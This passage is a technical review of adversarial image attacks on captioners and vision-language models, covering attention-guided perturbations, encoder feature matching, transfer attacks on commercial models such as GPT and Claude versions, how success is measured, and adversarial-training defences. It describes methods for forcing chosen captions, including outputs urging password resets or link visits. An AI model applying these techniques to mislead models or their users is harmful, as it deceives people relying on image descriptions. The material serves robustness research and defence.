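The formula covers only small changes. If a region has a weight of 0.01, raising its score by 0.1 adds just 0.001 to its weight, but raising its score by 5 brings the weight to 0.60. A region with a low weight can therefore still be a useful target if the attacker can raise its score enough. In their study of attention sinks, Zhang and colleagues made random image tokens dominate the map by editing the keys, but an attacker who can only change pixels may not be able to shift attention as much.

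A bright region of the attention map can also be a poor target. If it is an attention sink, its content may hardly affect the output. Because the encoder mixes information between regions, the pixels that matter may lie outside the bright one. An attacker without access to the model has to take the map from another model, which may attend to different places.

Where the attacker changes the image also matters more under some limits on distortion than under others. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) changes a fixed number of pixels, so each pixel changed in the background leaves one fewer to change in the main object. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) limits the average change, so leaving one area alone allows larger changes in another. *When and Where to Attack?* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) limits the change to each pixel value separately, so leaving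 one area alone doesn't allow larger changes elsewhere. Its attack is called SAGA, and the revised version of the paper is titled *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*.

| | AICAttack | Ask, Attend, Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any worse caption | A caption close to a chosen text | A caption close to a chosen text |
| Access to the target model | Captions only | Captions only | None while computing the perturbation |
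| Source of the map | *Show, Attend and Tell* | An image classifier | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Search | Differential evolution | Differential evolution | Gradients from CLIP models |
| Limit on distortion | Number of pixels and change to each | Average change | Largest change to any pixel value |

SAGA limits each pixel's change separately, so leaving one pixel alone does not let another change more. A perturbation of the whole image can also leave everything outside the bright regions unchanged, so the best perturbation of the bright regions can't beat the best perturbation of the whole image. This counts against Kwak and colleagues' argument that changing unimportant regions too early wastes a limited budget. The map can help only by guiding the search to a good perturbation in the steps available, or to one that transfers better.

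### Attention against a random choice of pixels

AICAttack adds up the attention maps of all the words in a caption and keeps the half of the picture with the most attention. It changes 500 pixels in this area when attacking *Show, Attend and Tell*, and 1,000 when attacking BLIP, a later captioner that takes larger images. Each colour value may change by up to 50, presumably out of 255.

The search uses differential evolution, which improves a set of candidate perturbations without gradients. It creates a new candidate by taking one existing candidate and adding half the difference between two others. If the three change a pixel's red value by 10, 30 and −10, the new candidate changes it by 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. The search keeps the new candidate if it gives a caption with a lower BLEU score.

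Li and colleagues also tested a version that picks pixels at random. The table shows how much each version lowered BLEU scores on MSCOCO, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Choice of pixels | *Show, Attend and Tell*: BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | BLIP: BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.062 |
| Brightest for each word | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.127 | 0.066 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
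| Brightest for the whole caption | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.131 | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.066 |

On *Show, Attend and Tell*, changing random pixels did 95% to 99% as much damage as changing pixels chosen with attention maps. The only large gap between the two methods is in BLEU-2 on BLIP, but the BLEU-1 scores for the same captions differ by 0.001.

The version that combines the brightest pixels from each word's map did worse on *Show, Attend and Tell* than choosing pixels at random. Li and colleagues attribute its weakness to words such as "a" and "in", whose maps include background pixels. But a random choice also includes background pixels, so this doesn't explain why the word-based version did worse.

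Li and colleagues also varied the size of the area the attack picks pixels from. A larger area mostly made the attack stronger, and they suggest that a narrow one misses important parts of the picture. If the brightest pixels in the attention map were the best ones to change, narrowing the area should have helped. The search can move the chosen pixels, which may make the guided and random versions more alike.

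Another of their tables lists a BLEU-1 drop of 59.1 points, instead of 12.7, for apparently the same attack on *Show, Attend and Tell*. The two numbers add up to exactly 71.8, the original score, so one table seems to list the remaining score as the drop. A remaining score of 12.7 is hard to believe, because even unrelated captions share words such as "a" and "on". But if it were correct, the random pixels would have done slightly more damage than the guided ones.

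### A map of where the target might fit

*Ask, Attend, Attack* uses CLIP to find the ImageNet category closest to the target text, then Grad-CAM to mark the areas of the photograph that raise an ordinary classifier's score for that category. The resulting map shows where the picture already resembles the target, whereas an attention map of the original caption would show the areas the captioner attended to when it described the picture correctly.

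The map sets how far each pixel may change at the start of the search. A pixel with a map value of 0.8 has four times the range of a pixel with 0.2. Differential evolution then looks for changes that bring the caption closer to the target text.

Before this, Zeng and colleagues collect words that the captioner produces for slightly altered copies of the photograph and build the target text from them. They tested the attack with and without this word list and the map, on *Show, Attend and Tell* and on ViT-GPT2, a transformer captioner. The table gives METEOR scores against the target text for two limits on the average change. The captions of the unaltered photographs scored about 0.2.

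| Version | ViT-GPT2, limit 25 | *Show, Attend and Tell*, limit 25 | ViT-GPT2, limit 15 | *Show, Attend and Tell*, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 0.398 | 0.364 | 0.378 | 0.341 |
| Without the map | 0.541 | 0.642 | 0.461 | 0.438 |
| Complete attack | 0.696 | 0.855 | 0.556 | 0.617 |

Using the map raised the score by 0.10 to 0.21, and using the word list raised it by 0.18 to 0.49. The choice of target caption therefore mattered more than the choice of pixels, which fits the earlier evidence that unlikely captions are harder to force. In one example, the captioner produced "a bird is flying through the air" for the target "a bird is flying through air". For the target "a giraffe is eating grass", which used no words from the list, it produced "a person is cutting a piece of food".

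The gain from the map is less certain than it looks in the table. Zeng and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, and the standard deviations range from 0.15 to 0.31 for the complete attack. If these were calculated across the ten repeats, the gain on ViT-GPT2 at the higher limit is only about 1.5 standard errors. Still, the map helped in all four settings.

Without the map, the attack shrank the range of every pixel by the same proportion. This comparison shows that an uneven perturbation worked better than an even one, but not that the map was right about which pixels to change. Using another photograph's map would test this, because the perturbation would be just as uneven but in the wrong places. Zeng and colleagues tried maps from several classifiers and got similar results, but these maps all marked much the same areas.

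### What happens to the attention when an attack hits the brightest region?

SAGA takes one attention map from Qwen3-VL-8B's description of the photograph. The attack begins with the most attended regions and expands in ten stages to cover the whole picture. The map stays fixed, so it doesn't reflect later changes in the model's attention. At every stage, SAGA changes the pixels to increase the picture's similarity to the target text, as measured by CLIP models.

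Kwak and colleagues base this design on two sets of measurements. For the first, they paired each of ten photographs with five target texts, chose 20 random regions for every pair, and measured how much one small update in each region improved the attack, for a total of 1,000 measurements. In most layers of LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B, updates helped more in regions with higher attention.

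The relationship is fairly weak. For LLaVA-7B the correlation was about 0.3, so attention accounted for roughly 9% of the variation. Kwak and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation in each model, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for a layer picked in advance.

The factor $a_i$ in the formula for the attended vector also can't explain the correlation if the loss comes from CLIP, as it does in the attack itself, because CLIP doesn't use Qwen3-VL's attention weights. Both models probably respond to the same prominent objects, and the map may just show where those objects are.

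The second measurement concerns the redistribution of attention. Kwak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of photographs and target texts, and divided Qwen3-VL's grid of 576 patches into the brightest tenth, the next tenth and the remaining 80%. They then attacked only the brightest tenth, $H$. If the attack changes only the scores inside $H$, the softmax multiplies all the other weights by the same factor. A region $R$ outside $H$ with total weight $m_R$ then gains

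$$m'_R - m_R = m_R\,\frac{\Delta_H}{1-m_H},$$

where $m_H$ is the original weight of $H$ and $\Delta_H$ is the weight it loses. The table compares this prediction with the measured averages. The totals and percentages follow from the average weights per patch.

| Region | Average weight per patch | Measured change | Predicted change | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest 10% | 0.00684 → 0.00345 | −50% | | 0.39 → 0.20 |
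| Next 10% | 0.00174 → 0.00249 | +43% | +32% | 0.10 → 0.14 |
| Remaining 80% | 0.00111 → 0.00142 | +27% | +32% | 0.51 → 0.65 |

Kwak and colleagues conclude that attention moves to the next most salient region. This holds per patch, since the next-brightest tenth of patches gained about 2.5 times as much attention as the dim patches. But there are eight times as many dim patches, so together they received about three quarters of the freed attention. The attacked tenth remained the brightest on average, so the attack flattened the map more than it moved the peak.

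Attacks on random regions also lowered the attention on the brightest tenth of patches, but that attention moved mainly to the dim patches. The extra gain in the next tenth therefore seems to depend on where the attack is placed. Part of any shift could also come from a change in wording, because the maps average over the description that Qwen3-VL generates, and an attacked photograph may get a different description.

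Kwak and colleagues also tested the formula on individual photographs. Predicted and measured gains correlated at 0.36 in the next tenth and 0.70 in the remaining 80%, which supports the formula reasonably well. For the whole area outside $H$, they report a correlation of 0.409, and about zero when the attack was applied to random regions. But the weights sum to 1, so the area outside $H$ must gain exactly what $H$ loses, and both correlations should be 1. The calculation must differ from the published description, so the contrast with random regions is hard to interpret.

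### How much does the order add?

Kwak and colleagues compare SAGA with M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which take random crops from the whole picture. An attack succeeds if a language model rates the similarity between the new caption and the target text above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kwak and colleagues also ran SAGA's schedule on random regions and on the least attended ones. These are the results for 1,000 photographs on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash:

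| Schedule | Where the attack changes the picture | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No stages (FOA-Attack) | Random crops of the whole picture | 35% |
| Stages | Least attended regions | 46.2% |
| Stages | Random regions | 47.2% |
| Stages | Most attended regions | 51.8% |

Even on the least attended regions, the staged attack did far better than FOA-Attack. SAGA beat FOA-Attack by 17 points, of which about 12 came with the stages (or with other differences in the optimisation) and fewer than 5 with attention. Chance alone would typically move a difference between two of these rates by about two points, so the gain from attention is probably real, but the gap between random and least attended regions could easily be due to chance.

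On Qwen3-VL-235B, the schedule itself brought no such benefit. The staged attack succeeded in 64.8% of cases on the most attended regions and 60.5% on the least attended ones, compared with 61.5% for FOA-Attack.

Concentrating the perturbation isn't enough by itself. SAGA's average success rate across models fell from 49% to 35% when the attack stayed on a single bright region instead of widening. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which ignore attention, averaged 39% and 40% on four models for which SAGA averaged 49%. These averages include GPT-5 mini, whose results are doubtful because M-Attack's success rate there is 35% at the usual threshold but 24% at a looser one. Loosening the threshold can't lower the success rate for the same captions.

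The schedule's settings mattered about as much as attention did. Using five stages instead of ten lowered the average from 49% to 43%, and thirty stages gave 46%. Attacking one region per stage instead of three gave 42%. Kwak and colleagues appear to have compared these settings on the same models used for the main results, which may favour SAGA slightly over the older attacks.

The source of the map made a small difference. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, SAGA succeeded in 65% of cases with a map from Qwen3-VL-8B. With a map from LLaVA-7B, it succeeded in 61%, no better than FOA-Attack. Against LLaVA-7B, SAGA succeeded in 69% of cases with that model's own map and 67% with the Qwen map. A suitable map seems to help a little. SAGA also changed the pixels about 16% less on average than the two older attacks.

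This benefit may not require attention weights. Many photographs have their main subject near the middle, so a schedule that starts at the centre and works outwards might do about as well as one that follows Qwen3-VL's map.

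## Are current vision-language models open to the same attacks?

Attackers can still make current vision-language models describe things that aren't in the picture. But most recent attacks, including Kwak and colleagues' SAGA, target the subject of the description without specifying its wording.

Changes in the models explain much of this shift. An early captioner wrote one short sentence per image, always in the same style. A large language model answers whatever the user asks, so a perturbation tuned for "Describe this image" may fail when the user asks "Is there a dog?" The best-known commercial models are also closed, so attackers can only send pictures through a website or a programming interface. But developers often build their models around a ready-made image encoder such as CLIP, which helps attackers because anyone can download it.

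### Copying the features of another picture

An attacker who has the encoder can ignore the decoder. They choose a target image, such as a photograph of a dog, and alter the original until the encoder produces nearly the same features for both. With $E$ for the encoder, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(I+\delta) - E(I_{\text{target}}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

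An exact match would make the decoder describe the dog, whatever the prompt, but in practice the match is only partial.

In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) attacked the early captioners through the image encoder alone, using no information about the decoder. They trained a generator, a network that turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation, to bring photographs of one class closer to a single target image, as measured by features from an inner layer of the encoder. At the largest of four distortion settings, *Show and Tell* gave the altered photograph exactly the same caption as the target image in 64.1% of cases, and *Show, Attend and Tell* did so in 66.7%.

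Chen and colleagues' attacks on the encoder's class label had changed only 22.4% and 34.5% of captions, under a much looser criterion. (In their own comparison, Aafaq and colleagues credit Show and Tell with 66.7%, which is the other captioner's result.)

These results also suggest that *Show and Tell* may be easier to attack than it had seemed. Xu and colleagues' attack had succeeded 55 percentage points less often on it than on *Show, Attend and Tell*, but the gap was between 1.6 and 7.4 points when the attack bypassed the decoder. Aafaq and colleagues attribute the earlier gap to gradients having to travel back through the decoder, which suggests that it reflected a weakness in the attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the successful perturbations were larger on *Show, Attend and Tell*, with a mean L2 distortion of 10.65 against 6.56 at the largest setting.

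*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, the August 2026 study with the tank and the ambulance, applies the same idea to four small open models. It pairs 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target images and runs 50 steps of the iterative gradient sign method on the encoder alone. A language model judges whether the one-sentence description of the altered photograph has the same main idea as the target's. The untargeted version pushes the features away from the original and succeeds if the judge finds a different main idea.

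| Model | Targeted, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 | Targeted, $\varepsilon$ = 0.20 | Untargeted, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Destroying a description is easier than replacing it, although the study doesn't report how often the judge finds a difference between two descriptions of the same unattacked photograph. The limits on pixel changes are generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 allows a change of about 13 steps out of 255, and a limit of 0.20 allows 51, which a viewer would probably notice.

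The study calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but quadrupling the limit didn't help the attack at all, so the optimisation may have failed to match the features that matter. The 2025 attack that made models reply with a conference's name worked through the decoder, and it succeeded about as often on the related Phi3 as on other models.

The main advantage of attacking only the encoder is that it takes less compute. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

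### Why the attacker loses control of the words

The feature-matching loss does not depend on the caption's wording. If the target image shows a dog on a beach, "A dog runs along the shore" and "A brown dog is standing on the sand" are equally good outcomes, even though "dog" is the second word in one and the third in the other. The decoder determines which caption is generated.

The attack also replaces too much to change just one word. To get "a dog is holding a donut in her mouth", the attacker would need a target image of a dog with a donut, perhaps an edited copy of the original photograph. Even then, the model might word the rest of the caption differently, as in "A dog carries a doughnut".

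*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) shows that an attack through the decoder has the opposite weakness. The paper compares a decoder attack with a feature-matching attack, TokRA, on Qwen3-VL, using 469 pairs of MSCOCO photographs. TokRA aligns every visual token of the altered photograph with the token at the same position in the target image. It does this for the main token sequence and for the three sets of extra features that Qwen3-VL adds to its early layers, which together are all the language model receives from the picture. The decoder attack uses teacher forcing to make the model answer "What is the main object in this image?" with the target's name, such as "cat".

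They then asked the model about each altered photograph in separate conversations. An attack met their strict criterion if the model's answers identified the target as the main object, the target as present, and the original object as absent. With a limit of 4 steps per pixel value, TokRA met all three conditions in 38.2% of cases and the forced answer in about 24%. With a limit of 16 steps, TokRA reached 72%, while the forced answer stayed near 24%.

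Teacher forcing did better than feature matching on the one question used to optimize the attack. It did worse when the model had to describe the picture freely or say that the original object was absent, because its loss raises the probability of "cat" after one prompt but does nothing to lower the probability of "dog" after another. Feature matching therefore misleads the model more consistently across prompts, although teacher forcing gives control over a word when the prompt is known.

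TokRA often left a mixture of source and target content. At 4 steps, the model confirmed the target in 80.6% of cases, more than twice the strict rate. In one example, an attack from dog to cat made Qwen3-VL describe the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original photograph. Zhang and colleagues call this mixing semantic fusion. The result resembles a one-word substitution, but the attacker didn't choose which parts of the original scene would remain.

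All the strict rates depend on a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. On the older LLaVA-1.5, TokRA did not converge within its 500 steps.

### One pattern for every photograph

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) returns to attacks through the decoder and looks for a single perturbation that works on any image. It targets BLIP, a transformer captioner from 2022, with full access to the model's weights.

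The attack first finds the patches that receive the most attention across a small batch of photographs. It then optimises the pixels in those patches to make BLIP write "a picture of a balloon" or a similar phrase. Every photograph gets the same pattern in the same places. The patch attack it builds on does not limit how much a pixel in a chosen patch can change, so the result is likely to be a few visible squares of noise, each 16 pixels wide.

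With seven patches, attacks on 50 unseen MSCOCO photographs succeeded on average 94% to 96% of the time for three groups of target words. Parekh counts 577 patches per image, but a 384 × 384 pixel image has only 576 of this size, and the extra one is presumably a summary token. Seven patches are about 1.2% of the image by either count.

| Target word | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
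| cake | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| bottle | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| wires | 10% | 86% | 94% |
| embonpoint | 34% | 96% | 94% |
| eschew | 34% | 62% | 94% |

The verb "eschew" hardly ever follows "a picture of a", but with seven patches the attack forced it as easily as "wires". The language prior seems to have offered little protection once the attack could change enough pixels. Parekh says that none of the words in this group occur in MSCOCO's training captions. That can't be right for "cake", because Chen and colleagues' copy of Show and Tell was trained on MSCOCO and generated a caption mentioning a cake.

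The paper claims to generate arbitrary target captions but never defines success. Its examples include "a balloon with a heart on it" and "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which contain the target word but not the target phrase. Its success rates therefore seem to count any caption that contains the keyword. The paper also doesn't test randomly chosen patches, so the attention map's contribution is unknown.

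### Models behind an interface

To attack a closed model, attackers compute the perturbation on open encoders and rely on it transferring to the closed model. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read an instruction, such as a request to make a picture look like a pair of stuffed bears. A second network turns the language model's internal vector into a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 16 steps. This network does not take the photograph as input, so the same perturbation can be used on any image.

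The training loss moves the altered image's CLIP features towards those of a target image. In the test, each commercial model captioned both images, and a language model rated the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues counted scores above 0.3 as successes.

| Model | DarkLLM, success | DarkLLM, mean similarity | M-Attack, success | M-Attack, mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.7% | 0.29 | 87% | 0.47 |
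| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 0.28 | 86% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.6% | 0.24 | 63% | 0.29 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.6% | 0.23 | 69% | 0.32 |

M-Attack has an advantage because it optimises a separate perturbation for each photograph.

The mean similarities put DarkLLM's success rates in a different light. Even if every failure on GPT-5-mini scored zero, the successes would average only 0.24 / 0.586 = 0.41. The judge's instructions describe scores between 0.3 and 0.5 as "Related but not highly similar". The means also limit how many attempts could have passed a threshold of 0.5. If a share $p$ of all attempts scored at least 0.5 and the other successes at least 0.3, then

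$$0.5p + 0.3\,(0.586 - p) \le 0.24,$$

so $p$ is at most 0.32. With the higher threshold, the success rate on GPT-5-mini would fall from 58.6% to about a third at best, and on Gemini-3-Flash to about a quarter.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, do use 0.5, and they test newer models. Their attack matches the target image in several open encoders at once. It compares the overall feature vectors of the two images. It also groups each image's patch features into ten clusters, pairs the clusters across the images, and pulls each pair together, giving less weight to poor matches. At each step, the attack averages gradients over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation depends less on any one encoder. *One Attack to Fool Them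 All* (2026) attributes weak transfer to a related problem, which is that earlier attacks match only the encoder's final layer and overfit to the model they were built on.

The table compares this attack with two earlier ones on the same 1,000 image pairs, with the same limit of 16 steps. Jia and colleagues tested the last three models in August 2026.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
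|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer models weren't consistently harder to attack. The success rate fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, fell less from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, and rose slightly from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash. Changing the attack made a bigger difference. On GPT-5.5, the original M-Attack succeeded in 28.5% of cases and the new attack in 69.6%. A low success rate may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a robust model.

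The results also depend on the choice of images. The new attack averaged 85.5% over six commercial models on a set of 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues also used to choose their settings, but 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs. DarkLLM's results come from about 100 images.

These tests send prepared images to the models under controlled conditions. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The perturbations evidently still worked after whatever processing the websites apply to uploads, at least in these selected cases.

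### Why the percentages can't be ranked

A reader who sets the early results beside the recent ones might conclude that models have become more robust.

| Study | Model | An attempt succeeds if | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Show and Tell | the caption is the target sentence, word for word | 95.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | *Show, Attend and Tell* | one chosen word appears at its chosen position | 89.1% |
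| Aafaq and colleagues | Show and Tell | the caption is identical to the target image's | 64.1% |
| Parekh | BLIP | the chosen word appears, apparently anywhere | 94% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | the model names and confirms the target and denies the original | 38.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | a judge scores the similarity above 0.3 | 58.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | a judge scores the similarity at 0.5 or more | 61.4% |

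An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Aafaq and colleagues scored one attack on Show and Tell in four ways. It succeeded 64.1% of the time when the caption had to match the target exactly, and 73.5%, 81.9% and 90.1% of the time when the caption only needed a METEOR score above 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, respectively. In one example, the target was "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", and "a dog that is laying down on ground" counted as a success at the lowest threshold.

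The criteria also do not form a simple scale from strict to lenient. Suppose the target is "a dog is playing tennis" and the model writes "A brown dog chases a ball across a tennis court". This caption fails if the attack requires the exact sentence or requires "dog" as the second word. It passes as a keyword attack, and a judge would probably score it above 0.5. The caption "a dog-shaped balloon floats over a field" might also pass a careless keyword check, but the judge should reject it.

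*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) deals with this last problem by counting a target only if the caption presents it as part of the scene rather than as a printed motif. Its attack, which was computed for image classification, put the target into the captions of several older models in 29.86% of cases with ordinary photographs and 41.11% with infrared ones. *VisInject* counts an answer as disrupted when its similarity to the original answer falls below 0.85, so an attack can score highly on that measure without producing any word of the target.

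The attacks also differ in their access to the model and the size of their changes to the image. Chen and colleagues had the model's weights, and their average change was about half a step per pixel value. Jia and colleagues had no access to the commercial models while computing the perturbation, but could change each value by up to 16 steps. High success rates are still possible with access to the weights. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly 100% success for targeted captions on LLaVA with its original encoder.

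Even the same attack can have very different success rates in different studies. AnyAttack, which also uses a trained network to produce perturbations, succeeded in 53% of cases on GPT-5-mini in Sun and colleagues' best version, but in less than 1% on every commercial model that Jia and colleagues tried. The studies' different success thresholds (0.3 and 0.5) can't explain the gap, because the mean similarity, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.22 in the first study and at most 0.032 in the second. The studies also used different models, images and training. In Sun and colleagues' table, switching AnyAttack to a different training loss lowers its success on GPT-5-mini from 53% to 5%.

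### One word in a current model's caption

No published study appears to have forced a chosen word at a chosen position in a current model's caption and measured how that word's attention map changed. A similarity score would be a poor test of such an attack. "A woman is playing tennis" and "a dog is playing tennis" share a setting and an activity, so a judge might score their similarity above 0.3 even when the image has not been altered.

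Several attacks cover part of the experiment. *V-Attack* replaces one concept, such as a dog with a cat, but doesn't control the rest of the sentence. The forced answers on Qwen3-VL fix a single word, but in reply to a question rather than in a caption. Parekh's target phrase fixes the position of the chosen word, but the examples suggest that the success rates don't depend on that position. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang and colleagues tracked attention to the whole image, not the attention maps of individual words.

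The attack should be feasible on an open model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that made LLaVA output a fixed string in 94% of attempts while changing each pixel value by at most 4 steps. A researcher could use a similar loss and set the target to the model's own caption with one word changed. The new word may take more tokens than the old one, which can shift the positions of later words. The researcher would then have to align the two captions by word before comparing their attention maps.

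## Which defences reduce these attacks, and at what cost?

The most effective defence so far is to replace a vision-language model's image encoder with one trained on attacked images. In published tests, the best of these encoders blocked every targeted caption, although attacks could still make the descriptions worse. Defences that need less computation add noise to the picture, change the prompt or check for unusual attention patterns, but they offer less protection against an attacker who knows about them.

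### Training an encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the perturbation that does the most damage within a fixed limit, such as changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The outer step adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that damage, and the next inner step attacks the adjusted encoder.

Two early methods for CLIP define the damage from an attack differently. TeCoA (Mao et al., 2022) uses photographs with labels such as "dog" and "cat". The inner step weakens CLIP's match between the photograph and the correct label, and the outer step restores it. This training preserves the information that separates the labels, but a caption may also need other details, such as the dog's colour or the beach behind it.

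FARE, from the 2024 paper *Robust CLIP* by Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no labels. With $E_0$ for the original encoder and $E$ for the new one, it solves

$$\min_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_{I}\ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \lVert E(I+\delta) - E_0(I) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The inner step moves the attacked photograph's features as far as possible from the original encoder's features for the clean photograph, and the outer step moves them back toward those features. Because the features stay close to the originals, a language model trained with the original encoder can use the new one without retraining.

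A robust encoder's stable features protect a word only if the captioner scores that word far enough above the alternatives. Suppose "woman" scores 3 points above "dog". With the ordinary encoder, an attack shifts the difference by 5, which puts "dog" 2 points ahead. If the robust encoder reduces the shift to 1, "woman" stays 2 points ahead. But if "couch" scores only 0.5 points above "bed", the same 1-point shift changes the word to "bed".

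### Do robust encoders stop targeted captions?

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) found that attacks on LLaVA's original encoder almost always succeeded, and also tested robust encoders. The main one, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder. Its developers had trained it on attacked images from a web-scale collection of pictures and texts, without keeping its features close to CLIP's.

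To select encoders, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear layer that converts each encoder's features into CLIP's, then checked how well the converted features classified attacked images. Encoders trained on images and text together did better than smaller ones trained only on ImageNet labels. The researchers used the linear layer only for selection, and for the main experiments they trained LLaVA with each encoder in the usual way.

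*Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which reports many of the same results, gives exact success rates for targeted attacks. The attacker had full access to the model and ran 10,000 optimisation steps on each of 25 MSCOCO photographs. The three target outputs were an instruction to visit a web link, the sentence "Please Reset Your Password", and an insult followed by a refusal to answer. Sim-CLIP is another fine-tuned encoder that stays close to CLIP, and AdvXL-G is a larger model related to AdvXLCLIP-L.

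| Encoder | Success at 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | CIDEr of the attacked captions at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| FARE | 0% | 0% | 12% | 53.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | 0% | 0% | 2.67% | 71.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 0% | 0% | 0% | 109.6 |

(These CIDEr scores are 100 times larger than those on the scale used for the early captioners.)

Malik and colleagues describe attacks on FARE at 8/255 as "largely successful", which is hard to reconcile with the other study's 12%. One difference is that they retrained FARE for images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224, which gives an attacker 2.25 times as many values to change. They also tuned the language model differently. In both studies, FARE resists the attacks at 4/255 and weakens at 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both budgets.

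A success rate of 0% in 75 attempts doesn't rule out occasional successes. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of almost 4% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. The attempts also shared 25 photographs, so they provide less evidence than 75 independent ones.

The choice of targets matters more for one-word attacks. "Please Reset Your Password" is unrelated to any of the photographs, so the attack must override nearly everything the encoder provides. Changing "woman" to "man" might require a much smaller shift in the features. Neither study tested a one-word substitution, but one untargeted example comes close. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the caption "A woman sitting on a couch with a laptop" became "A woman sitting on a bed with a laptop", which shows that a single noun can change while the rest of the caption stays the same, even with a robust encoder.

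### What robustness costs

Malik and colleagues measured caption quality on 500 MSCOCO photographs before and after untargeted attacks. The ordinary attack uses one human caption and 100 steps. The stronger one tries several human captions, then attacks the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision. The model in the last row also had adversarial training during LLaVA's second training stage, which teaches it to follow instructions.

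| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered photographs | Ordinary attack, 4/255 | Ordinary attack, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 15.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L lowers the score on unaltered photographs by only one point, compared with almost 13 for FARE, but it still loses more than half its score under the stronger attack. At the same budget, FARE's score falls from 48.6 under the weaker attack to 17.9 under the stronger one, which shows how much a weak attack can overstate a defence's robustness.

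Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weaker results to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's features. But AdvXLCLIP-L was also trained on far more attacked images, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. A fair test would require training a FARE-style encoder on the same web-scale data.

Adversarial instruction tuning improves captioning by 3 points under the stronger attack but reduces it by 7.5 on unaltered photographs. It helps more with questions about images, where average accuracy rises from 25.9% to 30.2% under the stronger attack and falls from 51.9% to 49.4% on unaltered images. Training is also slower because each batch needs three additional attack steps. Increasing this to five did not improve robustness.

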